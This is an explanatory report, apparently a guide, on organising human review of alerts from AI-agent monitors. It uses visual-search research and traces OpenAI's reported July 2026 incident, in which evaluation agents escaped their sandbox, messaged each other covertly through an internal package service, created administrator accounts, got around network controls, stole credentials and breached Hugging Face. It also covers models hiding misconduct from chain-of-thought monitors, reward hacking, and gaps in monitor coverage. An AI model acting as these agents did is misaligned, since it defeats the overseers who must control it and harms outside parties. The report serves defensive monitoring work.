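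If the coding agent wrote "I will use this password to get into the customer database", even a weak reviewer model would flag it. If the agent wrote only that it was fixing the test, the reviewer model would still have the tool calls that opened the database and contacted the outside server. But theft and a legitimate data transfer can involve the same actions, so the reviewer model would have less evidence for telling them apart.

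OpenAI says that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. This makes a harmless-looking transcript weaker evidence that the session was harmless, though it does not show that Astra's reasoning has become less informative or that the model hides anything.

Staff would find it hard to tell from the size of the queue that the company's reviewer model was keeping fewer critical alerts. If less informative reasoning caused the model to keep 80% of critical alerts instead of 95%, the number reaching staff would fall from 17.1 to 14.4, but the whole queue would shrink only from 267 alerts to 264.

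If developers reduce a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI says it observed this in earlier work. When its monitors flag part of a training run, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This preserves the model's reasoning as evidence for the monitors, but the model still learns from any misconduct that earned a reward.

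Probes avoid some of this difficulty because they don't read the written reasoning. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models get rewards by cheating instead of doing the task, and says that probes can detect it in real time and at scale. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internal activity, so it has a commercial interest in the result. *Rogue AI agents*, a forum post, questions whether such signals improve safety more than simpler monitoring of behaviour would. The monitor in Gao's tests that caught none of the 38 attacks at a strict threshold also read internal activity. OpenAI's probes have an easier task because they only pass suspicious cases to another model, so they can tolerate many false alarms. A company could test whether probes are worth using by comparing them with a cheap model that reads only the agent's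 actions, setting both to pass on the same number of sessions, and counting the critical cases each misses.

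## Organising the reviewers' work

With the reviewer model in place, about 267 alerts a week reach the invented company's staff. About 17 are critical, and staff who recognise 70% of those miss about five. They have time for another 133 reviews a week, which the company could use to help them notice more of the critical alerts. Psychologists have tested several ways to do this in visual search, but none of the search experiments below had people read transcripts of AI agents.

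### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the results of several remedies for the low-prevalence effect that Wolfe's group tried in 2007. Adding common decoys helped only if they were the same kind of object as the rare target. Adding a common tool made people better at finding a rare tool, but adding a water bottle to 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that was in 1% of bags.

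Bursts of frequent targets worked better. People searched 1,000 X-rayed bags for weapons at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these bags, the researchers inserted ten 40-bag bursts with feedback, in which half the bags contained a weapon. People then missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than they did at 50% prevalence. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made their criterion more lenient.

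Later studies of airport trainees and of cytologists, who examine cells for cancer, found that bursts also raised d′. Chen and Howe warn that the benefit fades within a few dozen cases, although the trainees still did better on the set of bags after their burst.

When targets are rare, feedback after every answer usually makes people less willing to report one, but in this study people got feedback only during bursts when targets were common. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used these bursts to judge how common targets were overall. The company should therefore be wary of confirming every correctly closed routine alert.

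Bursts also take up reviewers' time. At the same ratio, the company would add 107 cases a week, or about 27 hours of reading, and each burst of 40 would keep a reviewer from real alerts for ten hours.

### Probe trials

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the inserted cases out instead. They had 102 students look for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, with and without 50 extra displays that gave feedback. Some students saw the extra displays in a single burst, while the others saw them as "probes", which always contained a T and appeared at random among the ordinary displays. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

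Probes mostly improved detection of the kind of target they contained. When students looked for two letters and every probe contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. In another experiment, 80% of the probes contained one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently probed letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the smaller rise could be chance. Probes improved detection even without feedback, but feedback seemed to help with the less frequently probed letter.

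Eye-tracking suggested a reason. When there were probes, students looked first at shapes resembling the frequently probed letter, although they still looked at about 17 of the 24 shapes in an empty display, as they did without probes. Similarly, a reviewer who has just seen several probes about outside servers might look for a server address first and pay less attention to deleted log entries.

If the company inserted one probe for every five real alerts, staff would get about 53 probes a week, which would take 13 hours to read. If every probe showed an agent copying data, and staff came to recognise 78% of copying instead of 70%, they would catch about one more critical session a week. They would be no better at spotting log tampering, so tampering should make up a larger share of the probes than it does of real cases.

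Nobody can write probes for a kind of harm they haven't thought of. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes a possible alternative. Novices who learned to recognise 14 categories of harmless item, instead of the threats, could then search simulated baggage effectively. Reviewers could similarly study ordinary backups, database migrations and test runs, so that anything else stands out.

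### Catch trials against a second reader

Chen and Howe tested whether inserted cases, which they call catch trials, could replace the second reader in breast screening. At the Australian service they studied, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. Seven pairs of students imitated this procedure with artificial images, 4% of which contained a target, and other students acted as the third reader. In the alternative procedure, only one student read each image first, and used the time saved to read extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target to 44%. Two more students could then confirm or reject whatever the first had marked, and a mark counted if either of them confirmed it.

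The catch trials probably increased both hits and false alarms when the targets were letters, and the evidence for a higher d′ was weak. Hits probably also rose when the targets were fuzzy discs that imitated tumours, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial.

The study compared catch trials with a second reader, not with a single reader working normally, so its result doesn't show that catch trials are useless. If everyone involved independently recognised 70% of targets, the double-reading procedure would catch 78% and the single-reader procedure 64%. The catch trials seem to have made up for the lack of a second reader.

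The false alarms are a more serious objection. Becker and colleagues found almost none, but the letters they used were easy to tell apart once someone looked at them. Alerts that have passed two automated checks are probably more like the discs, which were easy to confuse with the background.

Whether the extra false alarms matter depends on their cost. If reviewers' false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 20%, the company would intervene needlessly in about 50 of its 250 routine alerts a week instead of about 17. If this caught one more critical session and prevented $500,000 of harm, the extra interventions would be worthwhile unless each cost more than about $15,000. The calculation would be very different for a screening service that recalled one healthy woman in five.

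### Threat image projection

Airports already insert fictional threats into real baggage screening. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener detects it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fictional. Airports use the results for training and for monitoring individual screeners, who must take remedial training if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

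Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports with the system than at those without it. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how the choice or frequency of images affects detection.

The company could insert altered copies of past critical sessions into its queue as tests. The screen should identify a test as soon as the reviewer makes a decision, before anyone stops a real agent or wakes a colleague. With 53 tests and 17 real critical alerts a week, about three-quarters of the alarming alerts would be tests, and reviewers might assume that a real one was a test. Reviewers should therefore follow the full procedure for each alert unless the screen shows that it is a test. The company can also use the tests to measure how often reviewers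 catch critical alerts.

### Reward, motivation and deception

Kunar and colleagues ran five experiments on motivation, including the one with false reports about missed cancers. Participants searched 500 images, 4% of which contained a target. Each result below compares two groups of 20.

| What the researchers did | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers | Fell | Rose |
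| Also falsely told them that they were raising too many false alarms | No reliable change | Rose |
| Asked them to sign a pledge to do their best (letters) | Fell | No reliable change |
| Asked them to sign the same pledge (mammograms) | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Gave them an emotive passage about why the search mattered (mammograms) | Fell | No reliable change |

The last result is the most useful for the company because it was achieved without deception or a detectable increase in false alarms. The passage mentioned the harm from both kinds of error. A company could give reviewers an honest account of the harm a past incident caused, but the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last over months of work.

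Rewards have given mixed results. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), online participants searched under a time limit for three targets that differed in prevalence, earning points towards a £25 lottery. Giving rare targets more points than common ones, instead of equal points, helped people find the rare targets faster and miss fewer of them. Prevalence still influenced performance more than reward did, and the researchers cite two studies with contradictory findings.

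A bonus for each critical alert found would also encourage reviewers to escalate doubtful alerts. The company could base the bonus on seeded tests, where it knows the right answer, and reduce it for needless escalations.

False performance reports are hard to defend at work, where they can affect someone's pay or job. People who received the discouraging reports also rated their own effort lowest, and a team that discovered the deception would have reason to doubt accurate reports later. Seeded tests need much less deception, because reviewers can know that tests occur, and roughly how often, without knowing which alerts are tests. Chen and Howe told participants about the catch trials because they did not think a clinic could deceive its radiologists, and participants' criterion still became more lenient.

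### Double reading and specialisation

The evidence conflicts on whether having two people read the same alert reduces misses. Kunar and colleagues cite Wolfe's 2007 experiments as evidence that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that it does not.

As with automated stages, a second reader helps less if both readers tend to miss the same targets. If each misses 30% of targets and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. If each still misses 30%, but 10% of targets are so hard that everyone misses them and the other errors are independent, both will miss about 14%. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the same person saw the same displays twice, most errors were random, so a second look has a good chance of finding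 the target. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, attributes repeated misses to features of the target. A missing log entry could have the same effect for an alert, since a second reviewer would lack the same evidence.

The company must also decide what happens when its reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers check every alert, each recognises 70% of critical alerts and wrongly escalates 7% of routine ones, and their errors are independent. If the company acted when either reviewer escalated, it would catch 91% of critical alerts but also act on 14% of routine ones. Requiring both to escalate would reduce the share of routine alerts acted on to 0.5%, but would catch only 49% of critical alerts.

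Reading all 267 alerts twice would take 534 reviews, but the company has time for only 400. It could instead use its 133 spare reviews to reread a random selection of the roughly 238 alerts that the first reviewer closed. That selection would include about three of the five critical alerts that the first reviewer missed. A second reviewer would catch two of those three if the reviewers' errors were independent, and none if both reviewers made the same mistakes.

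Dividing the work by type of harm may also help. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when they split the target types between them than when one person looked for every type. The company could send suspected tampering to one reviewer and suspected copying to another. Tampering would then be less rare in the first reviewer's queue, but an alert sent to the wrong specialist might be harder to catch.

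### Shift length and rotation

The search experiments give little guidance on how long a reviewer should work. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them between tasks to protect their attention, but they do not specify a rotation length that experiments have shown to work.

*Error-prone states in visual search*, another conference abstract, reports that errors tend to follow soon after other errors, especially in tasks without feedback. A short break after a reviewer misses a seeded test might therefore help, but the researchers reanalysed existing searches and did not test breaks.

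If four people share the 400 reviews, each spends about 25 hours a week reading alerts. The company could divide this time into two-hour blocks, with other work such as improving alert rules in between. But rotating reviewers more often means more handovers, and a half-finished investigation can get lost during a handover.

The company could compare schedules by assigning reviewers at random to short or long blocks and counting how many seeded tests they catch. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 80%, it would need about 290 tests under each schedule, which would take 11 weeks in total at 53 tests a week.

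### What the alert shows

A reviewer needs to know what happened, why the system flagged it and what to do. For the agent that copied the customer database, the alert might contain this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | An engineer asked the agent to fix a failing test |
| Evidence | The log lines in which the agent read the password, opened the database and sent data to an outside server |
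| Reason for the flag | The task did not require customer data, and no agent had used that server before |
| Not yet known | Whether anyone authorised the transfer, and who owns the server |
| Action expected | Pause the agent now, then contact the database owner |
| If nobody can resolve it | The agent stays paused |

The evidence should come from the record of the agent's actions, not the agent's description of them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, and that experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its behaviour. The alert can show the log lines before the reviewer model's verdict to limit overreliance on that model.

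Some displays that seem helpful may make little difference. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* found essentially no benefit in six experiments that showed people which parts of an image they had or had not examined. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reached a similar conclusion. Marking the parts of a session log that a reviewer has not opened might work better, because a reviewer can easily forget an entire file, but the company should test this before relying on it.

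The question reviewers answer also matters. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the object most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect returned in a later experiment, where people made the same choice and then decided whether the object was a target. The company could ask reviewers to pick the most suspicious of ten alerts to investigate first, but they would still have to decide whether to act on it.

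### The default decision

Reviewers will sometimes run out of time before they can decide, so the company has to choose in advance whether the agent continues or stops when that happens. Letting it continue means missing every critical alert left unresolved, while stopping it causes a needless pause for every routine one.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can show that a top-level alert is false. The alert of 27 June shows how much the choice between pausing and continuing can matter. A security tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks machines for ways in. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using a software-package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Staff let the evaluation continue, and a week later the agents' activity made the service unavailable.

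If the new rule had applied and the alert had been at the top level, staff would have had to pause the evaluation, because their investigation had confirmed the activity. Pausing it might not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which the agents exploited a separate vulnerability.

The rule can change the consequences of each error for the reviewer, though not how much harm a missed event does. When the default is to continue, a reviewer who stops an expensive run has to justify the decision, while one who wrongly lets it continue may never hear about the mistake. When the default is to pause, the reviewer needs evidence to let the run continue, but can pause it without proving that anything was wrong.

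Suppose a needless pause costs the company $2,000 and a miss costs $500,000. Pausing is then better when the probability of a critical event is above about 0.4%. If the pause would interrupt a large training run and cost $200,000, the threshold rises to about 29%.

The same reasoning helps determine which alerts the default should cover. The table uses the severity levels from the earlier 400-alert queue and assumes that reviewers leave the same share of critical and routine alerts unresolved.

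| Alerts covered | Critical | Routine | Pausing is worthwhile if each needless pause costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 7.3 | 12.7 | $287,000 |
| Medium level | 3.1 | 56.9 | $27,000 |
| Low level | 3.4 | 316.6 | $5,400 |
| Original queue, without levels | 18 | 5,000 | $1,800 |

If each pause costs $2,000, the company should pause unresolved alerts by default at all three levels. Applying this default to the original queue, however, would cost more than it saved.

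Thirty minutes is also too long for some events. An agent that can finish copying a database in ten minutes should stop as soon as the top-level alert appears, and the reviewer can use the half hour to decide whether to restart it. Abruptly stopping an agent halfway through changing a payment system could itself do damage, so its owner needs to define a safe stopping point beforehand.

Staff who want to avoid a pause could declare an alert false too quickly or lower its severity. The company can make this harder by specifying what counts as proof that an alert is false, such as written permission from the database owner, and by requiring a second person to approve any downgrade made during the 30 minutes.

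## Testing the system and tracing a missed alert

With the reviewer model in place and staff who recognise 70% of critical alerts, the invented company should catch about 12 of its 20 critical sessions a week. The company got that figure by multiplying estimates, and its ordinary records can't confirm it because nobody knows about the other eight sessions. To measure misses, the company needs to test the system on cases with known answers or search the sessions and alerts already passed over.

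### The rule of three

Suppose the company places 60 known critical cases in the live stream and the system catches all of them. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. It can't claim a much lower rate, since a system that misses 2% of cases would still catch all 60 about 30% of the time.

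The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n independent tests without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the miss rate. When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To get the limit down to 1%, the company would need 300 tests without a miss. A single miss in 60 tests raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

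The trials also have to be independent and resemble the cases the company cares about. Sixty copies of the same database theft amount to little more than one test. If 45 of the 60 tests involve copying data and 15 involve log tampering, the miss rate for tampering could still be as high as 18%.

Samples of ordinary sessions give much weaker assurance because critical sessions are so rare among them. If auditors read 10,000 sessions that the monitor did not flag and find nothing critical, the rule of three implies that up to 0.03% of unflagged sessions could still be critical, or about 300 in a million. The monitor flags 18 critical sessions a week, so its detection rate could be as low as 6%. To lower the upper bound to 20 missed sessions, the auditors would have to read about 150,000, and the detection rate could still be as low as 47%. At 15 minutes a session, reading 10,000 sessions would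 take all the reviewers' time for 25 weeks, and reading 150,000 would take seven years.

Those limits assume that auditors notice every critical session they read. Critical sessions are extremely rare, so the low-prevalence effect should be at its worst. If auditors overlook 30% of them, the upper limit after 10,000 apparently clean sessions is about 430 misses per million. A language model could read 150,000 sessions for $15,000 at the earlier price of $0.10 each, but the resulting limit would apply only to the kinds of critical session that the model can recognise.

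### Seeded tests, audits, replays and drills

A critical event can be lost because the monitor never flags it, nobody reads the alert, the reader doesn't recognise it, or nobody acts. No single method tests all of this equally well:

| Method | Never flagged | Never read | Not recognised | Not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded session, placed before the monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the test continues after the reviewer's decision |
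| Seeded alert, placed in the queue | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the test continues after the reviewer's decision |
| Random audit of unflagged sessions | Yes | No | No | No |
| Random audit of closed alerts | No | No | Yes | No |
| Replay of a past incident through the software | Yes, for that incident | No | No | No |
| Drill that reaches the pager | No | Yes, for top-level alerts | Partly | Yes |

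A seeded test is most informative when it starts with a staged session. Suppose the company stages 100 sessions in which a scripted agent copies invented customer data. If the company's estimates are right, the monitor will miss 10, the reviewer model will discard 4 or 5 of the rest, and staff will wrongly close about 26. The company would then be losing more cases because staff fail to recognize them than because of its software. The end-to-end detection rate would be about 60%, although with only 100 tests the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 69%. The company would need about 350 tests before a change and 350 after it to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%.

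Placing seeded alerts directly in the queue takes less work, but those alerts bypass the monitor and the reviewer model. A company that used only this method would measure a catch rate of 70% and might mistake it for the end-to-end rate.

Frequent tests also improve the performance they are meant to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If the company inserts 53 seeded alerts a week, as in the earlier training scheme, about 22% of the alerts that reviewers see will be critical instead of 6%. The measured rate is right while the tests continue, but if the company tests heavily for one week and then stops for six months, the result will be too favourable for those six months. Three seeded alerts a week would barely change the prevalence, but 60 tests would take 20 weeks.

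The seeded cases also have to look real. In describing how it measures alignment, OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The warning is about the models being tested, but a reviewer model could also notice that a seeded session contains an invented customer list and close the alert for that reason. Human reviewers might also recognize and close test alerts if every test came from the same account.

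Automated testers may uncover harms that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to alter a model's task and surroundings, watch how it responds, and adjust their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards would have detected the behaviour. A company could add recordings of such sessions to its own stream, though they would cover only the misconduct that the auditors provoked.

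Random audits can find real events of kinds that no tester has thought of, but their success depends heavily on what the company audits. About 5 of the 238 alerts that its reviewers close each week are critical, so a random sample of 60 closed alerts should include at least one critical alert in most weeks. If auditors instead read 60 unflagged sessions a week, they would find a critical one about once in 160 years. Audits of unflagged sessions are therefore mainly useful for finding very large failures, such as a new kind of attack that the monitor misses hundreds of times a week.

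In a replay, the company feeds the recorded log of a past incident through its current software. This takes little effort, so the company can repeat it after every change. If the company raised its threshold from 80 to 89, a replay of the session with the copied customer database would immediately show that a score of 87 no longer raises an alert. However, few companies have many past incidents to replay, and the people who tune the software usually know what those incidents contain.

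A drill sends a realistic top-level alert to the real pager without warning and ends only when somebody has stopped a harmless stand-in for the agent. It might reveal that a phone number is out of date, that the person on call lacks permission to stop a run, or that the agent keeps running after the responder tries to stop it. Twelve monthly drills without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of up to 22%. But faults like these usually persist until somebody fixes them, so even one drill has a good chance of exposing them, provided that some drills happen at night and on weekends.

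OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. After the July incident, it also announced automated probers to check regularly that its security controls still work.

### Figures worth tracking

A company that tests its system in these ways could collect dozens of statistics. Five are enough to reveal most serious problems:

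| Figure | How to measure it | Value at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end detection rate | Seeded sessions, followed until somebody stops the agent | About 60%, if staff act on every critical alert they recognise |
| Coverage, the share of sessions that reach the monitor | Compare the monitor's count with an independent one, such as billing records | Assumed to be 100% |
| Share of alerts that nobody opens | Queue records | 0% of 267, down from 92% of 5,018 |
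| Time from the start of the event to effective action | Seeded sessions, drills and real incidents | Unknown |
| Needless interventions | Count the harmless agents that staff stopped | About 17 a week |

The end-to-end detection rate is the most important measure because other improvements matter only if they raise it or help the company reach the same rate faster or for less money. The company should publish the rate separately for each kind of harm, with the number of tests behind it. It should also report needless interventions, because reviewers could reach a high detection rate by stopping nearly every agent.

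Measuring coverage requires an independent count of sessions because the monitor has no record of those it never received. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an outside review of OpenAI's earlier monitoring system. The review estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If the invented company's monitor covered 85% of sessions, and critical sessions were equally common in covered and uncovered traffic, the company's end-to-end rate would be 51% instead of 60%.

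An average response time can be misleading. If nine events take 10 minutes each and one takes 10 hours, the average is a little over an hour, which describes none of them. The company should record the slowest tenth as well as the typical case. It should also measure from when the harmful activity begins, because measuring from the alert leaves out the time the monitor took to detect the activity.

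The number of alerts closed per week isn't in the table. It goes up when reviewers work harder, but also when they stop reading.

### OpenAI's replay and its September detection

OpenAI used a replay to test whether its expanded monitors would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of them.

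The replay is good evidence that the software now reacts to this incident, but weaker evidence that it will react to the next one, because OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying what the agents had done. OpenAI's August report on the incident says its retrospective searches had become better at finding such behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If any of those improvements also went into the monitors, the replay tested them on an incident that had already been used to improve them.

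The lead time also depends on which event it is measured from. According to OpenAI's report, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, about 76 hours later. A lead of just over 30 hours fits better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July, when an agent got out of its sandbox and around the network controls. Other agents had first reached the internet through the same internal service on 26 May. Replaying the May activity would test whether the monitors could have caught the behaviour more than six weeks before the intrusion.

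A replay also doesn't test how people would respond. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to interrupt the agents, but they might not have decided to intervene, and the alert might not have reached them promptly. If OpenAI's working-hours limit on most paging applies to evaluations like the one in July, an alert at 8 p.m. on a Friday could wait for more than 60 hours, twice the lead time found in the replay. A weekend drill would test this.

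In September, OpenAI's monitors flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The model had reached the internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

This case tested much more than the replay did, because the monitor had to flag the event and somebody had to read the alert, take it seriously and act. However, the 18 minutes ended when a person started reading, so they don't include the time needed to stop the model. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one catch in one trial also can't rule out a miss rate of 90%. And the public knows about this escape because the monitors caught it. OpenAI couldn't have reported an escape that went unnoticed.

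### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

To trace a missed event, an auditor needs to know when it began, when the monitor flagged it, when a person first opened the alert, and when an action took effect. A missing time helps show where the event was missed. But if nobody recorded when a person opened the alert, the cause of the delay stays unclear, as in the 03:42 attack at the supercomputing centre.

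OpenAI has published enough detail to trace some of what happened before the July intrusion. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. Both these agents and agents in earlier training runs had learned to use Artifactory to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

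| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response | Where the event was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none at the time | Noticed but not acted on |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep | Staff investigated and let the run continue | Read but not recognised as critical |
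| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory stopped working | Staff rebuilt Artifactory, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | Acted on, but only in part |
| 8 to 18 July | OpenAI describes no alert | None | Never flagged |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff began to stop the runs the same day | Caught, after the intrusion was over |

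**26 May.** People made this observation, and OpenAI does not mention an automated alert. Agents had been leaving messages in Artifactory since 12 May, so the activity went on for two weeks before anyone is known to have seen it. OpenAI does not say what the team did with the information, but it acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. The observation seems to have been lost between teams, much as Target's warning was lost between Bangalore and Minneapolis.

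On 27 June, staff read the port-sweep alert and correctly traced it to the ExploitGym agents and their message board. They let the run continue, although the evaluation did not give the agents permission to move through OpenAI's network. OpenAI does not say why staff made this decision. Perhaps a port sweep seemed normal in a test of hacking skills, much as alerts about outdated Java seem normal to some analysts.

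"Not recognised" is the better classification for this event because staff apparently did not see it as an emergency. An auditor could also classify it as recognised but not acted on, since staff understood what the agents were doing. They may not have known that, on the previous evening, agents had given themselves administrator rights over Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. According to OpenAI, responders did not discover an unauthorised account until 5 July. If the procedure had required staff to check the list of administrators before letting the run continue, they might have found the compromise eight days earlier.

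**5 July.** OpenAI's report gives two slightly different accounts of how this signal arose. According to the main text, a monitoring system raised an alert, but the table of events has responders noticing unusual activity while restoring Artifactory, which had failed late on 4 July. If the table is right, the agents were detected because they had overloaded the service.

Responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory at administrator level, shut it down the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They dealt with the damaged service but left the agents' behaviour largely unexamined, although the response would look like a success in a log of alerts. The rebuild wiped the agents' message board, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the incident. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and built a new board. On-call staff had identified the old one on 27 June, more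 than a week earlier, but either the people who decided that evaluations could resume weren't told or the information didn't change their decision.

The intrusion took place between 8 and 18 July, when OpenAI's misalignment monitors were concentrated on its internal coding agents and were not running on these evaluations. A monitor might have flagged at least one event. On 9 July, network controls refused an agent access to the internet, and the agent then found another way out. Chetan Arora suggested treating this pattern as a warning sign. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's next alert.

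This kind of coverage gap is much easier to find than a low miss rate. A tester needs dozens of seeded cases to measure a 5% miss rate on critical events, but the first seeded case will fail if the monitor isn't running. One staged escape in an ExploitGym run would have exposed the gap.

**19 July.** The alert came at 12:03 UTC and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, separately from the intrusion at Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents obtained stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and found the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI does not say when a person first opened the alert, so the delay in stopping the runs could have come from waiting, from investigating or from working out how to stop them. If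 the alert had reached the top level under the later 30-minute rule, a pause would have been due at about 12:33.

### Hindsight and alert fatigue

Anyone who traces an incident backwards already knows which alerts mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the May observation and the June alert as warnings. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's statement, which was only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

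To judge the 27 June decision fairly, an auditor would need to know how many similar alerts staff had investigated that month and how many had turned out to be harmless. The company could also give responders ten real alerts, including the one from 27 June, without the outcomes, and ask which runs they would stop. If most responders let the 27 June run continue, the company should look for a fault in its rules or in the information it gives them. If most would stop it, the original decision may have had more to do with the circumstances of that day.

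The facts in OpenAI's technical report do not support alert fatigue as an explanation for the whole sequence, and the report never mentions it. Staff investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and there were apparently no alerts between 8 and 18 July.

Four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, according to The Decoder. But a large volume of evaluation data doesn't necessarily mean a large volume of alerts, and nobody has shown that the volume of data affected the decision on 27 June. To establish alert fatigue, an investigator would need records showing that responders received many similar alerts and began to investigate them less thoroughly.

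The distinction affects the remedy, because fewer false alarms would have done little about monitors that weren't running or an observation that didn't reach the right people. On 27 June, responders needed a rule about which findings require them to stop a run. OpenAI is now writing such rules. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and it intends to specify who can decide to pause an activity. Responders had found both kinds of behaviour on 27 June, so those triggers would have required them to escalate the alert even if they thought the evaluation explained it.
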